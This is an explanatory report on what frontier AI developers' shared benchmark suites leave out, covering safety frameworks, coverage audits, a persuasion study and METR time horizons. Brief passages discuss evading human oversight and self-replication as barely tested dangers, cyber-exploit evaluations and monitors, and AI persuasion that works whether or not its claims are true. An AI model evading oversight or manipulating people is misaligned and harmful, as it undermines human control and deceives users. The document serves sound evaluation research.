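# What the benchmark suites shared by frontier AI developers leave out

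## What do frontier developers test, and how much of it do they share?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are the best-known American ones, and Alibaba and Moonshot AI are two of their Chinese competitors. When developers release a new model, they usually publish a table of test scores and often a system card, which is a longer document on the model's risks and the tests behind the decision to release it. Most of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that people use to compare AI models. A developer's suite is all the benchmarks and other tests it runs on a model.

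Different developers use similar benchmark suites, which makes their models easier to compare. But if every suite leaves out the same capability, all the developers may misjudge it at once.

A benchmark score reflects both the model and its harness, the software that runs the test. The harness gives the model its tasks and tools such as a web browser or a command line, limits its time and output, and passes the result to the grader. The choice of harness can change the score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the release page for the company's flagship model of September 2026, reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games. OpenAI adds in a footnote that it used its own harness, which changes two settings to come closer to real-world use, so a tester with a different harness might get a different score.

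### The public benchmarks

Some benchmarks are written exams. MMLU, short for Massive Multitask Language Understanding, consists of four-option multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to professional law, and the grader only has to compare the chosen letter with the key. GPQA Diamond has 198 harder questions in the same format, covering biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote them so that a clever outsider would tend to fail even with a search engine. Guessing earns about 25% on either exam. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from experts in many fields. Most call for a short exact answer, such as a number or a name, which another AI model usually checks against the reference answer.

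SWE-bench gives a model the code of a real open-source program and a bug report or feature request, and the model has to write the change. The benchmark then runs unit tests, small programs that check whether the code behaves as it should. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks, all in Python, that human engineers checked for fairness. SWE-bench Pro is a later, harder set with larger changes and more programming languages.

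In Terminal-Bench, the model works at a command line inside a container, a sealed-off computing environment. It gets a written task, such as compiling an old program or repairing a server, and test scripts check the state of the container afterwards. OSWorld tests ordinary desktop work. The model sees screenshots, moves the mouse and types, and a script checks whether the right file or setting has changed.

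ARC-AGI tests whether a model can work out a rule it has not seen before. In the first two versions, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Every cell of its answer has to be right. ARC-AGI-3 uses games without instructions, and the score depends partly on how many actions the model needs compared with a human player.

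### Tests for dangerous capabilities, and what follows from them

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could help someone cause severe harm, or cause it by itself. Several of these tests look like the exams above. WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. They cover knowledge closely related to weapons work, because questions about the weapons work itself would be dangerous to publish. LAB-Bench, which is also mostly multiple choice, tests the everyday skills of biological research, such as reading a figure, planning a cloning experiment or finding the fault in a laboratory protocol. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about what went wrong in practical work with viruses, many of them with a picture. The model gets credit for a question only if it marks every true statement in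 a list and no false ones.

Cyber tests can be more direct, since a model can attack a real program in a safe environment. In a capture-the-flag task, the model scores by finding and submitting a string of text, the flag, hidden behind a security weakness. Two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, start from a known weakness in software and require the model to turn it into a working attack.

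METR, a non-profit that studies what AI models can do without human help, has collected a suite of tasks, most of them in software, and recorded or estimated how long each takes a skilled person. It uses a model's successes and failures on these tasks to calculate a time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

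These scores matter for release because developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or restrict release. Developers set out these thresholds in policies called safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) write in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that, under the logic of these frameworks, if an indicator of risk reaches a given level, the safeguards must reach a corresponding level, and if they cannot, the developer should pause. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the time of the study. Under California's SB-53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework.

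OpenAI applied the rule to GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that the model met the "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, the upper of the two levels in its framework, based on benchmarks and expert assessments. The experts found that Astra without its safeguards could break into hardened web browsers through previously unknown weaknesses. The released version refuses to write demonstration attacks, and automatic monitors can halt a task. Two months later, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), both GPT-6.2 models were rated Critical in cyber and High, the lower level, in biology and chemistry. Anthropic handles the same problem by releasing one underlying model as two products, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations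 have to apply for Mythos.

Deciding whether a benchmark score crosses a risk threshold takes a good deal of judgement. Stelling and colleagues graded the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds relied on words like "severe" without a measurable condition. Benchmark scores alone cannot show whether a company has reached such a threshold, so its staff have to decide what the scores imply, using only the tests they have.

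### How far the suites overlap

*Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) compared Indian models with four leading foreign ones in August 2026: OpenAI's GPT-5.6, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The table below combines that survey with OpenAI's release page for GPT-6 Astra and *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*, a Hindustan Times report on the scores for Anthropic's 5.2 models. A "yes" means the developer's own release page or system card, the survey or the news report gives a score for at least one of the developer's recent models. Claude scores that appear only in OpenAI's table, as on GPQA Diamond and BrowseComp, do not count, since OpenAI may have run those tests itself. The comparison does not include Google or Meta.

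| Benchmark | Kind of task | OpenAI | Anthropic | Alibaba | Moonshot AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | exam | no | no | no | no |
| GPQA Diamond | exam | yes | | | |
| Humanity's Last Exam | exam | yes | yes | | |
| ARC-AGI-3 | puzzle games | yes | yes | | |
| SWE-bench Pro | software repair | yes | yes | yes | |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | command line | yes | no | | |
| Terminal-Bench-Science | scientific work at the command line | yes | yes | | |
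| BrowseComp | finding obscure facts on the web | yes | | | yes |
| OSWorld 2.0 | desktop work | yes | yes | | |
| AutomationBench | business workflows | yes | yes | | |
| BenchCAD | computer-aided design | yes | yes | | |
| ExploitBench | cyber attack | yes | yes | no | no |
| PaperBench | reproducing AI research | | | yes | |
| Video-MME | questions about videos | | | | yes |

A blank cell marks a missing record, not a confirmed "no". Agarwal and Jain print only the best score in each group of models, so a second developer's result may not appear. The true overlap is therefore at least as large as the table shows. Even so, OpenAI and Anthropic share eight of these benchmarks. Three of the four developers report SWE-bench Pro, and Agarwal and Jain also count three of the four for BrowseComp.

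GPQA Diamond probably belongs in this group. Agarwal and Jain gave general knowledge and reasoning their top mark for standardisation, which requires three of the four developers to report a common benchmark, and GPQA Diamond is the most likely one. Their marks call for some caution, though, because they rated coding one step lower even though their own text reports SWE-bench Pro scores from three developers, which would earn the top mark under the same rule.

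The common set also changes quickly. None of the four developers still reports MMLU, and the release table for GPT-6 Astra includes no version of SWE-bench, although OpenAI reported a SWE-bench Pro score for the previous model. GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, ARC-AGI, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld remain.

That release table has 40 rows, some of them variants of the same benchmark. At least one of Anthropic's Claude models has a score beside Astra's in 27 of the rows, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash has one in eight. This is weaker evidence of sharing than it looks, because a rival's score in OpenAI's table does not prove that the rival chose to run the test. OpenAI ran the Claude models on a health benchmark itself, and the makers of OSWorld produced the Claude scores for theirs.

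A much larger collection of scores also shows developers' results concentrated on a few benchmarks. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) gathered 4,605 published scores on 64 benchmarks to measure how fast AI prices fall. Developers had published 26% of the scores. Their share was 40% on the ten long-lived benchmarks that Zhu used to link older models with newer ones, and 19% on the other 54. These shares imply that the ten benchmarks hold roughly half of all the results that developers reported about their own models. Part of this concentration comes from Zhu's selection rule, which required a benchmark to have at least ten scores on either side of July 2024. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, were also able to draw a set of commonly used benchmarks from five recent model releases, by Anthropic, OpenAI and the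 Chinese developers Zhipu, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

Agarwal and Jain stress that developers do not all run the same set of benchmarks, and that companies tend to publish the ones on which their own model does well. Tests that share a name can also differ. GPT-5.6 Sol, the main GPT-5.6 model, scores 88.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in their survey and 37.3% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 in OpenAI's table. For its Claude Fable 5.1 system card, Anthropic used modified OSWorld tasks and modified grading, while OpenAI compared the models on the official settings.

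Differences between developers' harnesses can keep them from making the same mistake when the fault lies in a harness, because another company's harness may not have it. But these differences don't correct faults in the tasks. For example, if no task in OSWorld requires a certain skill, changing the harness won't reveal whether a model has it.

Developers' dangerous-capability tests overlap most in their subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has chapters on biology and chemistry, cyber, and AI self-improvement, which is the ability to speed up AI development. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary on Anthropic's system card of the same month, covers biological threats, autonomy and cyber.

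The individual tests overlap as well. Among the four developers in Agarwal and Jain's survey, only OpenAI and Anthropic report any cyber results, and both report ExploitBench. In biology, the 2025 system card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and the model card for xAI's Grok 4 included the Virology Capabilities Test and parts of LAB-Bench. OpenAI has reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 43.5% on a version of LAB-Bench's protocol questions in which the model writes out its answer.

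Developers also share some of their outside testers. Hindustan Times names three for Anthropic's 5.2 models: METR, the British government's AI Security Institute, and a group called Frontier Design. Two of these have also examined OpenAI models. The institute examined o1 before its release in December 2024, and METR examined GPT-5 in 2025. An outside tester can catch what a company's own staff overlooked, but companies that rely on the same tester share its blind spots.

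### What each developer keeps to itself

Developers keep much of their testing private. Eight of the 40 rows in the GPT-6 Astra table are labelled "internal", including tests of design work, data science and database migration. OpenAI also built a ninth test in-house, a fresh version of ExploitBench. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports two more of OpenAI's own tests: GDPval v2, which uses projects from consulting, finance and design, and LifeVal, a set of difficult everyday tasks. Private tests may well fill gaps that the public suites leave, but outsiders see the scores at most. Without the tasks, they cannot tell whether two companies' private tests measure different things or the same ones.

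Developers also set different thresholds, so two with identical scores could reach different decisions. In OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2, one group of biology tests is relevant to the High threshold and another to Critical, while further tests are "additional informational assessments" separate from both. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure their own model's risk relative to what competitors have released, so developers' decisions are not fully independent.

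Some developers publish little. Alibaba and Moonshot AI have no cyber result in Agarwal and Jain's survey. Stelling and colleagues graded whole frameworks, and the scores ranged from 34% for Anthropic to 8% for Cohere, a Canadian developer. When a score is missing, the public can't tell whether the company ran the test and kept the result private or never ran it, in which case the company doesn't know the result either.

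### Three kinds of omission

A shared omission is a capability that several developers' suites all fail to measure. It can arise in three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

Sometimes no test exists for a danger. Safety frameworks mostly start from a fixed list of dangers, with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and cyber attack at the top, and developers build tests for those. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for risks nobody has identified yet. A dangerous skill outside the usual categories could therefore go untested at every company, and nobody would have a test result that showed the danger.

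More often a test exists but covers only part of the capability. The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can diagnose a failed experiment in writing, but not whether a novice using that model could carry out the experiment. SWE-bench has the same limit in a harmless field. Its unit tests check whether a code change works, but not whether the program's maintainers would want it. Readers who treat such scores as measures of the whole capability may overrate a model that scores high or overlook an untested strength in one that scores low.

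A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so high that it no longer separates them. MMLU reached that point years ago. ExploitBench reached it in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 78.5%. A perfect score gives only a lower bound on a model's ability. OpenAI also worried that the models might have seen the older software weaknesses before, so it built a new version from weaknesses of the previous three months. On that version, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol scored 5.5%. Astra's score had been about 1.3 times Sol's and was now about seven times. The change may be due to the old benchmark's low ceiling, earlier exposure to its contents, or a harder set of tasks in the new version, and the four scores alone are not enough to tell which.

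## Which capabilities do the shared suites barely test, and why these?

To find what a suite leaves out, researchers must compare it with a list of capabilities, and their choice of list affects which gaps they can find. They have tried lists drawn from psychology, European law, American labour statistics and the internals of a language model.

### Mental abilities

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) examined the 37 different benchmarks used in the documents released with GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro in late 2025. It sorted them using an existing three-tier list of human mental functions. The bottom tier holds functions that AI has largely mastered, such as understanding language. The middle tier holds functions where AI has made partial progress, such as planning, logical reasoning and working memory. The top tier holds functions that AI research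 has rarely explored, including cognitive flexibility (changing strategy when the rules change), social reasoning, self-reflection and lifelong learning. GPT-5.2 named the functions that each benchmark was designed to test, and the paper placed the benchmark in the highest tier that any of those functions belonged to.

Almost all the benchmarks fell in the middle, but Mineault and colleagues found two clear exceptions. ARC-AGI-2, the grid puzzles with unfamiliar rules, requires cognitive flexibility, and tau2-bench, in which a model must cooperate with a user who needs customer support, requires social reasoning. They found no such exception for self-reflection or lifelong learning.

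A small experiment by the same researchers shows the kind of weakness that can go undetected because of such a gap. They asked three models from late 2025, ten times each, to build a web page with three chess puzzles, each solvable in one move. The models could code a board with draggable pieces, but they most often set up invalid positions. In one case the program already contained a chess library that could have checked the position, but the model didn't use it. The researchers call this a failure of metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own work, and they think later models may well get this particular task right.

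The audit has weaknesses. The classifier was one of the three language models whose launch documents were under study. Mineault and colleagues repeated the classification 50 times to check its stability, but repetition can't expose a mistake that the model makes every time. The list also partly determines the result. If its top tier consists of functions that AI research has rarely explored, AI benchmarks are likely to test them rarely too. A few of those functions, such as touch and the regulation of bodily arousal, hardly apply to a language model.

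Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have both started reporting ARC-AGI-3, whose games come without instructions, so the suites now test cognitive flexibility more than they did. They still barely test learning from experience. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which a model plays a long strategy board game repeatedly. Models play it reasonably well from the start but have shown little or no improvement with practice. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, built the benchmark because a model that did improve with practice could become more capable than its developer had measured before release.

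### Dangers named in European law

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, took their list from the Code of Practice, which turns the EU AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models into concrete commitments. The Code names 13 capabilities and nine behavioural tendencies that developers should consider when assessing severe risks. The team collected 194,955 questions from six public benchmarks, including MMLU, Humanity's Last Exam and the social-bias test BBQ. They then used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to label each question with the capabilities and tendencies it tested.

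Human experts had labelled 597 of the questions beforehand as a check. The model's agreement with them was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for tendencies, measured by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's counts for ten of the 13 capabilities follow.

| Capability in the Code of Practice | Questions out of 194,955 |
|---|---|
| Long-range planning and forecasting | 851 |
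| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving people | 642 |
| Using tools or a computer | 191 |
| Offensive cyber | 31 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats | 17 |
| Reasoning about itself | 11 |
| Autonomy | 5 |
| Evading human oversight | 0 |
| Replicating or improving itself | 0 |
| Automated AI research | 0 |

By contrast, the model classified more than 100,000 questions as tests of a tendency to hallucinate, or present false information as fact. Most were ordinary MMLU questions, where a wrong answer counts as a hallucination.

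Developers may still test for these dangers despite the three zeros. Prandi and colleagues left out coding and mathematics benchmarks, and their six benchmarks include none of the dedicated dangerous-capability tests in developers' system cards. They acknowledge that companies also commission confidential tests from groups such as METR. OpenAI's own tests cover AI self-improvement. The six benchmarks also poorly represent today's suites. MMLU, which has since dropped out of use, supplied 59% of the questions. Humanity's Last Exam is still in use, but it did not appear in the company documents that Prandi and colleagues reviewed in 2025, and they added it as a test case.

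The audit does support the narrower conclusion that a model's scores on these six benchmarks provide no evidence about whether it could escape supervision. Readers would have to rely on tests that the developer itself ran and described for that evidence.

### Kinds of work

Developers sell their models as help with people's jobs, so labour statistics offer another list. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) collected 43 benchmarks for AI agents, which are models that act step by step in an environment such as a web browser or a desktop. The benchmarks include SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and OSWorld, and together hold 72,342 tasks. The team matched the tasks to O\*NET, a US government database that describes 1,016 occupations and 41 general work activities. GPT-5 labelled a sample of 10,288 tasks, and in a check of 90 examples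 it agreed with two human annotators about 90% of the time.

Computing and mathematics dominate the benchmark tasks but account for only 7.6% of American employment. Many other jobs are also mostly digital, so a focus on non-manual work doesn't explain the imbalance. The team classed 88% of management work as digital, yet management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples. Legal work is 70% digital and makes up 0.3%. Most tasks exercise "getting information" or "working with computers", and very few involve interacting with other people.

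*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) matched a larger set of 452 public benchmarks to the same 41 activities. It found benchmarks for 24 of them and none for the other 17, which are all physical or managerial. Wang and colleagues found that their tasks touched 35 of the 41 (85.4%). The counts differ partly because the two studies include different benchmarks (Wang and colleagues have two on physical work) and partly because deciding what counts as covering an activity takes judgment. For example, *Meta-Benchmarks* lists 21 benchmarks under "assisting and caring for others", but nine of them are versions of MMLU and another is WMDP, the exam on weapons-related knowledge. The share of tasks devoted to an activity is therefore a better guide to coverage than whether any task touches it.

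Even a reliable share needs careful interpretation, because a suite need not mirror the workforce, and the number of people in a job doesn't indicate how dangerous it would be for a model to do it well. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that software skills carry over into many other kinds of work. Their figures are most useful for showing how much the work that benchmarks test differs from the work people do at computers.

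### Concepts inside a model

People compiled all these lists and may have overlooked something. In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) took their list from a model instead.

A language model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite this list as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. Each entry tends to respond to one recognisable theme, such as English football or cooking times, and automatic methods label it. Bohacek and colleagues call these entries concepts. The dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has more than 45,000 of them.

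They fed ten benchmarks through the model and recorded how strongly each concept responded to each question, averaged over the length of the question so that long ones would not dominate. They then computed

coverage of a concept in a benchmark = the concept's total response ÷ the average total response of all concepts.

In a hypothetical benchmark where the average total response is 2, a concept with a total response of 3 has a coverage of 1.5. A concept counts as missing from the suite if its average coverage across the ten benchmarks is practically zero.

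By this measure, 314 concepts (about 1%) were missing, including the assistant explaining why it needs more information, the assistant explaining its own limitations, and regulatory compliance. The method also works on a single benchmark. In SWE-bench, compilation and computer security were among the most underrepresented concepts. This is easy to confirm by hand, because none of the benchmark's twelve software projects is a compiler or a security tool.

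It is hard to tell from the one per cent figure how large the gap really is. A question can mention computer security without testing any skill in it, so a suite can include a concept but leave the capability untested. The method can also only detect concepts that the model already represents, and the models in the study were all small open ones with at most about 8 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A stronger model might well reveal different gaps. The scores were stable when the team dropped a random fifth of the questions, repeating this 100 times. When they replaced the dictionary with one from a different model, they found the same broad themes but not the same individual concepts.

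Some gaps recur across the audits. Mineault and colleagues found little on social reasoning, Wang and colleagues found little on interacting with others, and Prandi and colleagues found only 642 questions on influencing people. Three of the four audits found little testing of whether a model knows its own limits. Because the audits' lists are very different, this agreement is better evidence than any one audit alone. The evidence would be stronger if the audits had not all used language models to label or sort, since these models may classify in similar ways.

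### Persuasion, a thinly tested capability

Persuasion shows how little a count of questions can reveal about what benchmarks test. Prandi and colleagues report that 88.2% of their questions bear on harmful manipulation, one of the four systemic risks in the Code of Practice, but they get this figure by counting every question about hallucination and bias as relevant. Only 642 questions, or 0.3% of the total, directly concern manipulating, persuading or deceiving. Even those are exam questions, and a model that answers them correctly may not be able to change anyone's mind.

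Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), mostly from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, tested persuasion in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In three of the experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with either an AI model or a human persuader, and then rated the proposal again. Half of the chats lasted longer than 14 minutes. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was an AI or a human. They measured the effect of persuasion as the difference from a control group that chatted with an AI about something non-political.

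The human persuaders had strong incentives, and the best in most groups could win £1,000. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
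| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The team then invited the debaters back and let 43 of them practise against the AI that had beaten them. After eight hours, they were still 4.1 points behind. The AI normally wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. The coached debaters drew level only when the researchers limited the AI to a human length and speed, which left it with a lead of 0.0 points (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

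Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it gives. The unrestricted AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12, and the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion well, whether or not the claims were true. So a benchmark that capped the length and speed of a model's messages, perhaps to make the comparison fair, would have shown AI to be about as persuasive as a trained debater.

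In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence over the control group, while Claude Opus 4.6 increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects faded, however. When the team contacted people again in September 2026, a median of ten months after the policy chats, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. The effect on donations was gone after four and a half months. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers by text about low-stakes decisions, so the result may not carry over to, say, a friend's advice or a face-to-face negotiation. Within those limits the result is strong, because the samples were large, the analyses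 were fixed in advance, and the AI led on all ten policy topics.

Developers' safety frameworks have given persuasion less attention over time. The first version of OpenAI's framework, in late 2023, tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons, model autonomy and persuasion. The April 2025 revision, *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three, and persuasion is not among them. OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), presents the change as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. Goldman and Kahn (2025) made the removal the headline of their Fortune report, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*. They quoted Shyam Krishna, a policy researcher at RAND Europe, who thought OpenAI might now regard persuasion as a broader social and regulatory matter.

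OpenAI said it removed the persuasion category because it already forbids using its products to manipulate political views and builds in safeguards. Mowshowitz objected to the change in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, but said that similar frameworks at other companies had no persuasion category either. If he was right, the removal left all of these frameworks without one, at least for a time. The GPT-6.2 system card still follows the three remaining categories.

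OpenAI's choice has some merit. An effect of two points after ten months is far from the severe harm these frameworks are meant to prevent, and a rule against political manipulation may prevent some of it. But a rule about use does not measure how persuasive a model is, or show whether the next one will be much more persuasive. The two-point effect also leaves the question of harm open, because people may talk to the same AI many times, and Hackenburg and colleagues list repeated conversations as something still to test.

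### Why the same tasks drop out

The persuasion study also shows why developers don't routinely run such tests on new releases. No script can grade the test, because success means changing a person's opinion. The study took seven months and 295 human persuaders, some earning £140 an hour. The researchers have released only 24 sample transcripts, since the rest often contain personal data and could help someone train a more persuasive model.

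Designers look for much the same things in any benchmark task. They want a program to grade the answers, so the task must specify exactly what counts as success. Each run should be cheap and quick. The task must also be expressible in text or code and safe to publish. Human graders, private test sets and simulated environments can get around some of these requirements, but they usually have drawbacks.

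The gaps in the audits fit this explanation well. Wang and colleagues attribute the dominance of programming to "methodological convenience", because programming tasks are easy to describe and their results easy to check. Management is harder to test because a manager's goals are often ambiguous and the consequences of a decision can take a long time to appear. Epoch AI says it is hard to test whether AI can do AI research because realistic experiments need large amounts of expensive computing power and the most important research happens inside companies that outsiders cannot see into. Mineault and colleagues add that some abilities leave few traces from which to build a test. For example, an insight happens once, and people monitor their own thinking in private.

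An example with invented numbers illustrates how much a few such requirements narrow a suite. Suppose there are 1,000 tasks worth testing a model on.

- A program can grade 400 of them.
- Half of those, 200, have an exact definition of success.
- Half of the 200 are cheap and quick enough to run, which leaves 100.
- Half of the 100 fit into text or code, which leaves 50.

Although none of the four filters is especially strict, together they leave only 5% of the tasks, and that is before anyone considers which are safe to publish. If five developers each picked 50 of the 1,000 tasks at random, they would cover about 226 different tasks. If they all use the same four filters, they cover at most 50 and leave the same 950 untested, even if no developer copies another.

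The example assumes that passing one filter makes a task no more likely to pass the next. But tasks that a program can grade usually also have an exact definition of success, so more than 5% would pass all the filters. If the filters overlapped completely, 40% would. The exact share matters less than the fact that the same tasks fail wherever the filters are applied.

It is harder to establish how much of the pattern the filters explain. Wang and colleagues infer the motive from the pattern of coverage, but other causes could produce a similar pattern. For instance, AI developers employ many programmers and may test what they know and what their customers pay for.

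Safety frameworks can apply a similar filter. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI's 2025 framework treats a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and immediate or irreversible. Requiring measurability is reasonable, since nobody can enforce a threshold without a measurement. But it means that a danger that is hard to measure is left out of the framework as well as the benchmarks, and the company has less reason to pay for a way to measure it. This doesn't explain the omission of persuasion very well, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured it. It seems more doubtful that persuasion meets the severity condition.

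Reusing old material is one of several habits that make the overlap larger than the filters alone would. MMLU is built from existing academic and professional exams, and other benchmarks are translations, extensions or harder versions of MMLU, so they tend to omit whatever the original exams omitted.

Coverage of a subject can also depend on a single benchmark. BBQ provides about 96% of the questions on social bias in Prandi and colleagues' collection. It covers nine characteristics, such as race and gender, mostly from a Western point of view, so every developer who relies on it has the same gaps in its bias testing.

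Developers also want comparable scores. A new benchmark can't show much about how a model compares with its rivals until they have run it too, so a developer has good reason to pick one that already has many results. Prandi and colleagues listed 23 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google had used. Only MMLU appeared in the documents of all five developers, but five others appeared in those of four. This preference for widely used benchmarks can keep a usable test out of the suites. Wang and colleagues' collection includes Sotopia, a benchmark of social interaction with 3,860 tasks. It was evidently not among the 37 benchmarks in the launch documents that Mineault and colleagues studied, since they found that only tau2-bench clearly tested social reasoning.

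### What common benchmarks make possible

Wanting comparable scores is sensible, because without common benchmarks nobody could tell whether a new model was better than last year's, or whether Chinese developers were catching up with American ones. Mineault and colleagues criticize the present suites, but they credit clear definitions of success, along with ample computing power and data, for rapid progress in vision, language and then programming. Wang and colleagues concede something similar about areas that are convenient to test.

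Scores on common benchmarks may also help predict capabilities that the benchmarks do not test. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single index, which works because the scores are highly correlated, even between subjects that seem to have little in common. If that pattern extends to untested subjects, a developer could estimate a model's ability in them from its existing scores, and the gaps would matter less.

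Whether the correlation extends to untested skills depends on why the scores rise together, which Epoch AI leaves open. A general ability, somewhat like human intelligence, may be behind them all, in which case untested skills should improve too. Or companies may work on each tested subject separately and make sure every release improves on all of them. The correlation would then reflect only where companies had put in the effort, and an untested skill could lag far behind.

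Persuasion is some evidence against this second explanation. The common benchmarks barely tested it, yet general-purpose models beat people who had trained for years. This result is only weak evidence for a general ability, though, because most of the models' lead came from writing far more and far faster than a person can. Without that advantage, they did no better than the coached debaters.

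## What do the suites miss about work that takes days or weeks?

The requirements that narrow the shared benchmarks affect long tasks most. A week-long test is expensive and hard to grade automatically, and it yields one result in the time that a short benchmark yields hundreds. Yet some dangers that developers test for, such as an AI research project that runs without people, involve work that would take a skilled person weeks. METR's time horizon is the best-known attempt to measure how close models are to doing such work.

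### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the method. It has four steps.

1. METR collects tasks of very different lengths and pays skilled people to do them. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so if one person took an hour and another took four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
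2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR counts each run as a success or a failure. Where a task gives a graded score, the pass mark reflects human performance.
3. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve passes through 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it passes through 80%.

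The curve in the third step is a logistic curve:

chance of success = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that best fit the agent's results. Suppose h is 16 hours and β is 0.86. For a 16-hour task, the bracket is zero, so the predicted success rate is σ(0), or 50%. For a 3.2-hour task, the natural logarithms differ by 1.61, and multiplying by β gives 1.38. The predicted success rate is then σ(1.38), or 80%, so the agent's 80% horizon is 3.2 hours.

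The first suite had 170 tasks. The shortest took a person about a second, and one three-second task was to identify which of four files was a shell script. Writing a program to convert data from one format to another took 56 minutes. Rewriting a tool for testing trading strategies to run 30 times faster took eight hours. On this scale, GPT-2 (2019) had a 50% horizon of two seconds and OpenAI's o3 (2025) had one of 110 minutes. The horizon had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but grew at about the same rate.

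METR's results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, explains that a horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people. A model with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

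### Where the measure runs out

To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't, and it now has very few that are too hard. METR's January 2026 version of the suite has 228 tasks, of which 31 take people eight hours or more and only five take 16 hours or more. METR has timed people on only a few of these long tasks and estimated the times for the rest.

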